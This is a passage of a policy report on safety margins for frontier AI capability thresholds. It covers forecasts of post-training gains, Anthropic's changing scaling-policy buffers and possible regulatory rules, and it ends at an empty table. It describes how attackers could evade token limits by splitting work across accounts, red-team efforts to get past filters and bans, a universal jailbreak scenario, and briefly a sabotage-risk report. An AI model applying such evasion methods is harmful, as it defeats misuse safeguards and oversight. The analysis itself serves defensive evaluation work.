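**Calculating the chance.** In a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation here is 0.499 ÷ 1.645, or 0.303. The middle forecast of 10 hours is above the 8-hour threshold by log₁₀(10 ÷ 8), or 0.097, which is 0.32 standard deviations. The chance that the horizon exceeds 8 hours is therefore about 63%.

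A reviewer can check this without the triangle formula. The table divides the first forecast into five equally likely cases and lists the gain each would need to reach 8 hours.

| Horizon under the simple protocol | Gain needed | Chance of a gain that large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 hours | 13.7 | 28% |
| 0.80 hours | 10.0 | 50% |
| 1.00 hour | 8.0 | 66% |
| 1.25 hours | 6.4 | 79% |
| 1.72 hours | 4.7 | 91% |

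The average of the five chances is also about 63%.

Most of the tenfold gain would be available on release day to anyone who could pay for the tokens. Once the model exists, the developer can test it with 50 million tokens. The measured score should then include the factor of 7, leaving an allowance of only about 1.4 for the scaffold and fine-tuning.

The calculation also assumes that the two errors are independent, but a model that turns out stronger than expected may also make better use of extra tokens. If the errors always moved together, the 90% range would widen to between 2 and 50 hours. The chance of passing the 8-hour threshold would fall slightly, to 59%, and a reviewer who looked only at that figure would miss that the chance of passing 24 hours had risen from about one in ten to nearly one in five.

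### If newer models gain more

The factor of 7 describes models that already exist, and the planned model may gain more. The 60% steeper trend that AISI found at the larger budget means that the ratio between the two horizons has been growing. Suppose the horizon at the smaller budget doubles every 4.7 months and the difference in slope continues. For a model released *t* months after the ones AISI measured, the budget effect would be

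7 × 2^(0.6 × *t* ÷ 4.7)

This gives about 12 after six months and 20 after a year. The table leaves unchanged the other gains and the width of the ranges. The table also includes a factor of 6, because one recent model in AISI's tests went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget rose.

| Budget effect | Middle forecast | Chance of passing 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.4 hours | 53% |
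| 7 | 10 hours | 63% |
| 12 | 17 hours | 86% |
| 20 | 28 hours | 96% |

A developer should treat the last two rows as a stress test, because they extend a short trend and their forecasts are longer than any task in AISI's cyber suite. Even the difference between the two measured values in the first two rows moves the chance by 10 percentage points.

How much to adjust for newer models depends on the field. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the two oldest of six models stopped improving early on FrontierMath, while later models generally kept improving with larger inference budgets. Longer attempts hardly helped any of the six on HealthBench. The assumption that newer models benefit more from larger budgets is therefore easier for a developer to justify for hacking than for giving medical answers.

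### Trying the method on past models

A developer can check whether its ranges are wide enough by choosing a past date and forecasting a model released after it, using only what had been published by then. It then compares each forecast with the matching result for that model, one under the simple protocol at release and one with the best methods available at the end of the period. This shows whether the prediction of the model or the allowance for gains was wrong. If the ranges are right, about 18 of every 20 results should fall within them. Few developers have 20 frontier models to test, so a good record on four or five is only weak support.

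Token budgets are an example of what such a test can reveal. Before November 2025, a forecaster might reasonably have set the budget effect at 1, meaning no gain. That month, models began to use budgets 10 to 50 times larger productively in AISI's cyber tests. In the worked example, setting the effect at 1 would reduce the total gain from 10 to about 1.8 and, with ranges of the same width, reduce the chance of passing the threshold from 63% to between 1% and 2%.

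Common statistical checks would have given little warning of a change like that. When AISI left out one model at a time from its February trend, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend looked stable. But the next two models exceeded the trend. This check shows how much the trend depends on any one model, but it can't show whether future models will follow it. A developer should therefore base its ranges on the errors of real forecasts, including those made just before a change, and not on how well a curve fits existing models.

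## Margins in developers' policies and in law

A forecast affects a training run only if a rule sets how far below the threshold the model must stay. Anthropic included such a rule with a numerical margin in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, then withdrew the number a year later. It has now published nine versions of the policy and explained many of the changes.

### The sixfold buffer of 2023

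In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to protections against theft and misuse. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

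Tests take time, so a model could pass the danger level between tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new training method improves a model as much as doubling the compute would, effective compute doubles. Anthropic also aimed to design the tests so that they gave a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern.

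Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and the next test is due at 396. That test gives a warning and training stops, with the danger level still about 1.5 times higher. The main text's only reason for choosing a factor of 6 between the warning and danger levels is that it is larger than the testing interval of 4, so training can safely continue while evaluators work.

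The buffer was mainly meant to absorb overshoot during training, but Anthropic also relied on it after release. If a deployed model proved able to reach the warning level because the original testers had not drawn out enough of its capabilities, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses. It expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

The buffer left for later gains depended on where training had stopped. The table applies the two annual rates of post-training gains from the earlier comparison, Anthropic's informal threefold and SaferAI's tenfold. Neither rate is well supported, so the months in the table are only illustrative.

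| Where training stopped | Factor left before the danger level | Time to use it up at 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the warning level | 6 | 20 months | 9 months |
| Just under four times the warning level | 1.5 | 4 months | 2 months |

Anthropic would not release a model in the second row without ASL-3 protections, so later gains in its capabilities would matter only if someone stole the weights or staff used the model internally.

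Anthropic also required a test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. This rule mattered because the policy suggested tracking effective compute through a measure such as cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a trigger based on this measure alone could miss much of the improvement after pretraining.

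Anthropic expected to need stricter rules at higher safety levels. It mentioned testing after every doubling of effective compute, or using a larger buffer to allow for how quickly people develop new elicitation methods. If a warning turned out to be overcautious because real danger was more than a factor of 6 away, Anthropic could write new tests, but it had to update the policy before resuming training.

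### The one per cent rule

The 2023 policy also set a limit on elicitation effort. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the 1% limit would be $1 million, the smallest computing budget OpenAI gave the imagined attacker in its gpt-oss study. Most of the fine-tuning in Epoch AI's 2023 survey would have fallen under the limit, but the reasoning training behind DeepSeek-R1 would have been far above it.

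The rule covered only known techniques, so it guarded against weak testing, while the buffer and the three-monthly tests had to account for later inventions. In its discussion of theft, Anthropic acknowledged a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread after new post-training improvements, because nobody could say how large those improvements might be.

Anthropic also did not count a model's refusal as evidence that it lacked an ability, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its safety training for less than 1% of the training cost. For ASL-3, Anthropic had in mind attackers from non-state groups, except about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state.

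Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the model's abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. This is the closest the versions compared here come to a pre-training case. But the forecasts were internal and non-binding, and were meant to inform executives or the board. An unfavorable forecast did not stop a run, though a bad test result during the run did.

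### Why Anthropic withdrew the numbers

In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure with general requirements. Evaluators should match the effort expected of attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), specific methods can go out of date when researchers discover new ones, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough for confident predictions of the exact buffer a model needs.

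Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy gives a more practical reason. On a page that collects updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps a list from October 2024 of the places where it had fallen short:

- it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late;
- some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers;
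- it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and relied there on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. The missing techniques deserve more attention than the three days. By Epoch AI's estimates for older models, either technique could have used up a sixfold buffer on some tests. The gain from step-by-step prompting was much smaller with newer models, so Anthropic may well have been right that it had not missed much. But it could not measure its buffer, and its tests left out methods that any user could try.

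Anthropic accepted the uncertainty because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

### Fourfold compute or six months

Version 2.0 also changed the testing schedule, requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Anthropic said the old three-month interval had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly.

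Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) based one of these triggers on effective compute, which referred to performance on automated tests in the risky fields compared with the last model to be comprehensively assessed. The other trigger was measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no measure of how much elicitation had improved. A model that met neither trigger needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, asked for it.

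A new model could fall just short of both of Anthropic's triggers for a full assessment, with almost four times the effective compute and almost six months of new methods. Six months of gains come to a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic's informal rate and 3.2 at SaferAI's. If the gains multiply without overlapping, the model would be about 7 times ahead of the last one Anthropic had fully assessed at the first rate, or 13 times at the second. With the three-month interval of 2023, the same calculation gives about 5 or 7.

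In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The policy defined "widely accessible" techniques as those that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure, but it did not define "surprising". A reviewer could argue either way about whether the late 2025 jump in gains from larger token budgets on hacking tasks was surprising.

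The elicitation standard was more concrete. Evaluators had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get past the model's refusals, and therefore test versions without safety training. They also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

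Anthropic said it included headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products in the months after testing. It gave no figure for this headroom and said the effects were very difficult to estimate.

Evaluators also had to forecast how much widely available techniques would improve before the next round of tests, and how the model would then score on the same tasks. These estimates were informal, and Anthropic hoped to improve them enough to rely on them for judgments about risk. Because they started from an existing model, they did not replace the 2023 forecast made before a training run.

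Two other rules partly served as a margin. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

Anthropic used an easier test as a warning for its AI research thresholds. If a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic considered it safe to conclude that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. The gap between those two abilities was a margin, although nobody had measured it.

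That margin did not last. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. The report did not depend on the model being unable to replace a researcher.

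### What version 3 dropped

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later, in February, and almost certainly dropped the elicitation rules then. The contents list of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has the same main sections as that of version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and the changelog records no change to the elicitation rules between the two versions.

The body of version 3.4 contains no numerical margin and no minimum standard for elicitation. The fourfold and six-month triggers are also gone. In their place, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The report must include test results and other evidence about each model's abilities.

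A six-monthly report resembles the old six-month test, but the policy does not require evaluators to retest older models with the latest scaffolds and budgets, so two reports in a row could rely on the same results. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. A new scaffold that makes an older public model more dangerous would not trigger this requirement.

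Version 3.4 is more specific about attackers. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. These descriptions help a reviewer decide who should play the attacker in a test. But the millions are the budget for the whole weapons programme, and the policy includes no estimate of how much the team would spend on running or fine-tuning the model.

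Later modification now comes up mainly as a security question. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that even capable attackers could not cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Anthropic did not restore the forecast before each training run. It has to explain in its Risk Reports how it decided whether to continue development, so the reports can affect later runs, but it can start a run without waiting for one. The main exception applies when Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but it can drop the delay once it no longer has a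 significant lead.

### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also the only part of version 3.4 in which forecasts count directly. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

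Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so at double speed it would grow 81-fold. The sixfold buffer from 2023 would last about ten months at the normal rate and about five at double speed.

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. In the amended prospectus, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic bases this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the first concerns models that do not yet exist.

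An outside review shows how hard it had been to decide from observed data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. This is so close to 2 that a 2% error in the estimate would have changed the answer. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

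A reviewer cannot check the forecast behind the November decision in the same way. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Zinner, the prospectus does not identify which models Anthropic expects to cause the acceleration, or when. The decision also concerns the pace of a whole company's progress and includes no estimate of how much one set of weights might gain after release.

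### Other developers, and the law

Anthropic's 2025 standard of a realistic attacker does not convert elicitation effort into points or a factor that a forecaster could apply to a score. Neither do the standards for elicitation effort from Google DeepMind's researchers and OpenAI's 2025 policy. METR's example protocol quantifies the effort itself, but METR's guidelines leave it to evaluators to declare that any safety margin they use is sufficient.

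In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety documentation during training, which is earlier in a model's life than most of these rules apply. The proposal does not require a full safety case, so reviewers should not treat the documentation as proof that OpenAI has established a limit on the capabilities outsiders could later add.

Legal duties need to be checked separately from developers' policies. A footnote to version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy explains that the company addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in other compliance documents, so the absence of margins from the policy is not evidence of what the law requires. OpenAI's separate framework for Californian and European rules applies to models already in use, so someone reviewing a pre-training case would need to look elsewhere for any duty that begins before the training run.

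The table compares the three main stages of Anthropic's policy.

| | Version 1.0, 2023 | Version 2.2, 2025 | Version 3.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Known techniques costing under 1% of training | What a realistic attacker could afford, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | No stated minimum |
| Attacker | Mainly non-state groups, including thieves of the weights | Moderately resourced groups, including thieves of the weights | Differs by threshold, from people with a science degree to teams backed by leading states |
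| Margin | 6 times in effective compute | Headroom of no stated size | None stated |
| Interval | 4 times in effective compute, and every 3 months | 4 times in effective compute, or 6 months of new methods | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with no duty to retest |
| Before training | Internal, non-binding forecast | No separate forecast; a pause if a model in training outgrows security | No forecast for each run; delays depend on competitors |

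Only one of the three versions gives a numerical margin, and none justifies a margin with measurements of how much models gain after release. Anthropic chose a margin of 6 because it was larger than 4. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six months so that its teams could do better tests.

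## Choosing a margin and revising it after training

Anthropic's sixfold buffer was one way to decide how far below a threshold a model must stay. A company or regulator can choose among at least four rules:

- **A fixed multiple.** Every planned model must stay below the threshold by the same factor, such as 4.
- **A margin measured for each domain.** The factor depends on how much earlier models gained in the field that the threshold covers, such as hacking or biology.
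- **A tolerated probability.** The developer must show that the chance of passing the threshold by the end of the period is below a set figure, such as 5%.
- **Approval that lapses or reopens.** The developer may go ahead until a stated date or event, and then has to make the case again.

A lapsing approval doesn't set the size of the margin, so a regulator has to combine it with one of the other rules.

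### The rules applied to one model

In the worked example, the hacking model had a forecast time horizon of 1 hour under the simple protocol, an expected tenfold gain by the end of the period, and a threshold of 8 hours, so whether it passes depends on which rule is used.

| Rule | Margin | Highest forecast that passes | The 1-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiple | 4 | 2 hours | Passes, at 4 hours |
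| Measured for hacking | 10 | 48 minutes | Fails, at 10 hours |
| 5% tolerance | About 32 | About 15 minutes | Fails |

The margin of 32 combines the tenfold gain with the forecast's 90% range, which extends a factor of about 3.2 either way. Only one result in twenty should fall above the top of that range. For the top to be 8 hours, the middle forecast has to be 8 ÷ 3.2, or 2.5 hours. Dividing that by the tenfold gain gives 15 minutes, which is 1/32 of 8 hours.

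The fixed multiple of 4 looks lenient here because it is less than half the expected gain. A model with a forecast of 2 hours would barely pass, yet its middle forecast after later gains is 20 hours, and its chance of exceeding the threshold is about 90%.

A margin of 10 isn't cautious either, because it equals the middle estimate of the gain. A model forecast at exactly 48 minutes would have an even chance of passing the threshold. The developer could instead use 25, the top of the range for the gain, and require a forecast of 19 minutes or less. A model forecast at 19 minutes would still have a nearly 10% chance of passing the threshold, because the forecast of the trained model may be wrong too.

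### The case for a fixed multiple

In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, Tom Davidson and his co-authors recommend testing a model with the best enhancements available and still treating the result as a lower bound. Developers could then add a safety buffer by taking protective measures, such as restricting deployment, before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. They could do this by lowering the success rate needed to pass a task, or the number of tasks a model has to pass. The survey's example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

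The survey doesn't specify how large the buffer should be. A fixed multiple is a specific number that applies to everyone. Any reviewer can check it with one division and will get the same answer.

A fixed multiple also leaves the applicant little to dispute. In the worked example, a developer could cut the estimated chance of passing the threshold from 63% to less than 2% by claiming that larger token budgets would add nothing. SaferAI's total varied about 2,000-fold depending on which of the values it considered defensible was used as the constant for overlapping gains. An applicant has an incentive to choose the value that favors approval, and a reviewer may have no data to show that it is wrong.

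Raman, Madkour and colleagues make a broader case for margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They want thresholds to leave room for uncertainty in estimating and reducing risk, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. They also quote the commitments 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, under which it should be possible to assess whether anyone has breached a threshold. A fixed multiple meets that condition more easily than a probability does.

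The applicant still makes the forecast, however, and could forecast the score for a weak scaffold or a tiny token budget. The required factor of 4 would then be applied to an artificially low number. A regulator who sets the factor therefore has to set the test protocol as well.

### Objections to a single number

**Gains differ by field.** Larger token budgets added about 12 points in difficult mathematics and almost nothing in medical advice, so a multiple suited to one field will be wrong for another. If the regulator chose a multiple large enough for the field with the largest gains, the rule would be needlessly strict everywhere else. Setting a separate multiple for each field would amount to measuring a margin for each one.

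Even that list would have to specify the elicitation method. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared models' first answers with their best over repeated attempts. Success rose by 14.2 percentage points on HealthBench and by only 6.4 on FrontierMath, whereas larger token budgets helped more on FrontierMath. Some of the HealthBench gain may be grading noise, but a regulator who tested only larger token budgets would conclude that medical questions need hardly any margin.

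Measured margins can also be too small where few people have tried to raise scores, as may have happened with Cybench. Biology could have the same problem, because researchers can't openly compete to solve dangerous tasks. A developer should therefore not use a smaller margin in such a field until its own team has seriously tried to raise the score.

**Newer models may gain more.** In AISI's hacking tests, the effect of a larger budget has grown from one generation to the next, so a multiple based on older models becomes too small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a related criticism of a policy it grades: the developer should explain how later gains differ between kinds of model, because reasoning models can often improve just by using more inference compute.

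The regulator could revise the multiple every year. This would keep the rule easy to check, but a model may outgrow the old multiple before the revision comes. The trend also doesn't apply to every method, so raising the multiple for every kind of gain would be an overcorrection. Splitting a budget across separate attempts tends to help newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

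**There is no agreed unit for the margin.** Anthropic's factor of 6 applied to effective compute, whereas the factor of 4 in the example applies to a time horizon, so the two are not interchangeable. The compute saved by a better training method can also vary with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function *f*. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach a given performance, the new one needs *C/f(C)*. A fixed multiple can safely be applied at a different scale only if *f* is constant.

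*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this finding as conclusive evidence against the usual model, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. Under that alternative, progress would eventually stop if developers stopped increasing compute. Another explanation the paper offers for the finding is that researchers developed methods suited to large models because compute was growing.

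*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute hides differences of scale, and that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. It still uses effective compute because the concept is a useful simplification and major AI companies use it in their planning.

That defence is reasonable for planning, where errors in different directions may cancel out. It is weaker for a threshold, because the decision concerns one model, often larger than any researchers have measured. The evidence comes from training methods, not prompts or scaffolds, so it doesn't show that later gains behave the same way. A regulator can avoid most of the dispute by stating the multiple in the units of the test, such as hours, but a factor of 4 may then represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

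**A large margin blocks harmless models.** Suppose the forecast for a planned model is 20 minutes. The model fails the 5% rule because 32 times 20 minutes is more than 10 hours. But its middle forecast after later gains is only 3.3 hours, and its chance of reaching the threshold is about 10%. If the forecast is sound and a regulator blocked ten such models, about nine of them would never have become dangerous.

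*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Developers who have seen several false alarms may stop taking the next one seriously.

A large margin is easier to defend if exceeding the limit leads to stronger protection instead of a ban, as it does with Epoch AI's buffer. The developer of a harmless model would have to pay for better security or accept limits on access, but could still train and sell the model. This defense fails if the required protection doesn't exist yet, because the developer has to wait just as it would under a ban.

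A regulator could make false alarms less harmful by approving training and release separately. It could let the developer train the 20-minute model in a secure facility, then decide about release once someone has measured the model's capabilities. This makes sense only if it is safe enough for the developer to have the model. If a stolen copy would be catastrophic, or if the model might cause harm during training, the regulator has to make the main decision before the training run.

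### What drives the factor of 32

The 5% rule ties the margin to the evidence, so a poorly supported forecast needs a larger margin. But the rule also depends on several assumptions that the applicant supplies. The table varies one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Margin | Highest forecast that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 32 | 15 minutes |
| The regulator tolerates a 20% chance | 18 | 27 minutes |
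| The regulator tolerates a 1% chance | 51 | 9 minutes |
| The gain is uncertain by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.5 | 23 | 21 minutes |
| The two errors always move together | 50 | 10 minutes |
| A larger token budget multiplies the horizon by 12 instead of 7 | 53 | 9 minutes |
| The actor cannot use a larger token budget | 5.5 | 87 minutes |

The token budget affects the margin most. Lowering the tolerance from 20% to 1% multiplies the margin by less than 3, but allowing the actor 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million multiplies it by almost 6. A reviewer who can check only one input should check how the budget affects the score.

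The calculation also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has enough past forecasts to test this assumption for large errors. With a 1% tolerance, a developer would need about a hundred forecasts to expect even one result above the limit. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, the true chance of passing the threshold is higher than stated.

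Raman and colleagues describe a similar problem in risk management for rare disasters. Estimates either depend on debatable assumptions or include so much uncertainty that they give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Supporters of a tolerated probability can answer that a broad range is useful, because it leads to a larger margin and gives the developer a reason to collect better data. But the developer can also get a smaller margin by claiming more certainty than it has. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum width for the range, based on the errors of earlier forecasts.

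The choice of 5% needs a justification too. Clymer and colleagues express risk as expected harm, which they calculate from three quantities:

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p(t)*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt. The average is over the amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. The harm the AI model adds is this risk with the model minus the risk without it.

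Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, a success causes $1 billion in damage, and a model above the threshold raises the average chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The added harm is 20 × $1 billion × 0.009, or $180 million a year. With a 5% chance of passing the threshold, the expected added harm is $9 million a year. With the 63% chance in the worked example, it is about $113 million. If a success in biology would do a hundred times as much damage, the developer could accept only a 0.05% chance of passing the threshold to keep the expected harm at $9 million. No forecaster could verify a probability that small, so in such a field the developer needs protection beyond the forecast.

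A fixed multiple can still serve as a minimum. With a minimum of 4, a developer that calculates a margin of 2 for its own model would have to use at least 4, and one that calculates 32 would have to use 32. This limits what a developer can gain from optimistic assumptions, but it does not protect against a calculated margin of 6 that should have been 32.

### Limits on access as a substitute

A developer that hosts a model can reduce the necessary margin by preventing some of the gains. Epoch AI suggests that developers need a smaller margin if they monitor the model's inputs and outputs, block risky enhancements, restrict features and limit how often people can use the model.

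If the actor in the worked example could use at most 2.5 million tokens on a task, the required margin would fall to about 5.5. The 1-hour model would then have about a 1.5% chance of reaching the threshold, so it would pass under the 5% rule.

That result depends on the limit holding for the whole task. A developer can count the tokens an account uses, but can't easily see that three accounts are working on the same attack. An attacker could ask the model to summarise its progress, then paste the summary into a conversation on another account. The developer therefore has to test the limit against people trying to get around it, and allow for any larger token budget they achieve.

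A developer can reduce the margin by keeping the weights private and controlling fine-tuning, but how much depends on the field. In the example, refusing to sell fine-tuning would reduce the margin by only about 9%, because most of the gain comes from tokens. The same restriction could reduce the margin much more in a field where the model needs fine-tuning to become useful.

**Monitored use.** Filters and account bans slow an attacker down. Clymer and colleagues estimate this delay by paying a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests through the safeguards. They then add the delay to the time an attacker would need to reach a given chance of success. Suppose someone with unrestricted access would need 60 answers to reach a 10% chance of success, which takes 30 days at two answers a day. If getting past the safeguards for those answers takes another 45 days, the same attacker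 needs 75 days, and many would give up before then.

In the paper, evaluators test account bans separately from the filters. Members of the main red team keep their accounts, but the evaluators tell them when they would have lost one and add time to their total. Another team works out how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. Without this separation, constant bans would leave the main team little time to look for weaknesses in the filters.

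These estimates apply to novices with less than $30,000, so they would not cover the well-funded actor in the worked example. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The calculation is more useful for comparing safeguards than for showing that a particular level of risk is acceptable.

All of these limits fail if someone gets the weights, because they apply only on the developer's servers. The 1-hour model that passed because of its token limit would again have at least a 63% chance of reaching the threshold. The actual chance would be higher because the gains would no longer stop after seven months.

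If the chance of theft during the period is 10%, the hosted model's overall chance of reaching the threshold is

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 63% = about 7.7%

The model passes the 5% rule comfortably while the weights are secure, but fails once the chance of theft is included. It would pass only if that chance were below about 6%. If the developer releases the weights, it can't count any of these limits and needs the full margin from the start.

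### Revising the margin after training

Once training has finished, the developer can replace parts of the forecast with measurements.

Testing after training should begin by repeating the forecast's protocol, with the same tasks, scaffold, token budget, feedback and number of answers the model may submit. In AISI's study, allowing repeated answers raised success rates by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A developer that changed the number of answers allowed between the forecast and the test could mistake the effect for an error in the forecast, or hide a real one. AISI's researchers recommend using the same protocol and range of budgets whenever evaluators compare models for a safety threshold.

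The developer can then compare the result with the forecast. If the model in the worked example has a horizon of 1.5 hours, which is within the expected range of 0.5 to 2 hours, the developer can multiply 1.5 hours by the estimated gain. If the horizon is 3 hours, which is above the range, the developer should find out why before using the rest of the forecast, because whatever made the model stronger may also help it benefit more from tokens or tools.

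The next test should use the budget the actor could afford. If the developer measures the horizon with 50 million tokens, the only gains left to allow for are those from a better scaffold and fine-tuning, a factor of about 1.4. If that estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, the required margin is 1.4 × 1.5, or 2.1. Ignoring measurement error, the model passes the 5% rule if its measured horizon is below 3.8 hours.

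The margin falls from 32 to 2.1 largely because the measured score already includes the sevenfold effect of the larger budget. Measured from the simple protocol, the new margin would be 7 × 2.1, or about 15. The reduction from 32 to 15 comes from replacing uncertain forecasts with measurements, and a developer can gain it by testing the model properly before asking for release.

The developer has to repeat the test when people find new methods or when tokens become cheaper. In the example, using 20 times as many tokens multiplies the horizon by 7. If the same relationship continues, each doubling of tokens multiplies it by about 1.6. A model with a measured horizon of 3 hours would pass at first, because multiplying by the margin of 2.1 gives 6.3 hours. If the price of running the model then halved, the actor could buy twice as many tokens, and the horizon would rise to about 4.7 hours. The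 same margin would then give nearly 10 hours, which would be enough to change the decision.

### Safety cases that change over time

A safety case needs a stated scope, meaning the conditions in which its argument holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of four components, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. When a safety case allows for post-training gains, its scope is the actor, access, budget and period it assumes. If any of these changes, the existing argument no longer covers the model.

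Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could keep such a case current. Their hypothetical developer follows three policies:

1. Before release, it tests the model and its safeguards, and releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
2. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. Its members can spend months on this, search the internet and buy methods on black markets.
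3. If the forecast shows that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

The developer has to know that a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues test this by simulating a sudden failure in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a simple method for getting past the safeguards on any request. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to carry out an attack, so a one-month response is enough. The parameters are illustrative, and a real developer would have to estimate its own delay.

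This procedure allows a smaller margin because the forecast only has to cover the time needed to notice and correct a problem. A developer that can respond in a month needs to forecast one month ahead if it tests continuously, but seven months ahead if it tests every six months. Clymer and colleagues generally prefer continuous testing, and want developers that test at intervals to make more conservative assumptions about the time between tests.

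The procedure doesn't work if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. The procedure also offers no protection once the weights are stolen or released, and neither do the repeated tests that Redwood Research proposes.

### What should reopen or end an approval

A developer should commit in advance to the specific events that will make it revise its margin, before it knows which ones will be inconvenient. Once customers depend on a model, the developer will be under pressure to explain away a bad result. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says the developer "may" test more often or change its alert threshold if "the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate", but the quoted passage doesn't require either step or give a rate that would trigger it. The paper gave the policy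 25% for its account of post-training gains and asked for more detail on its methods and forecasts.

The table gives more specific conditions for a hosted model. The numbers would depend on the case.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
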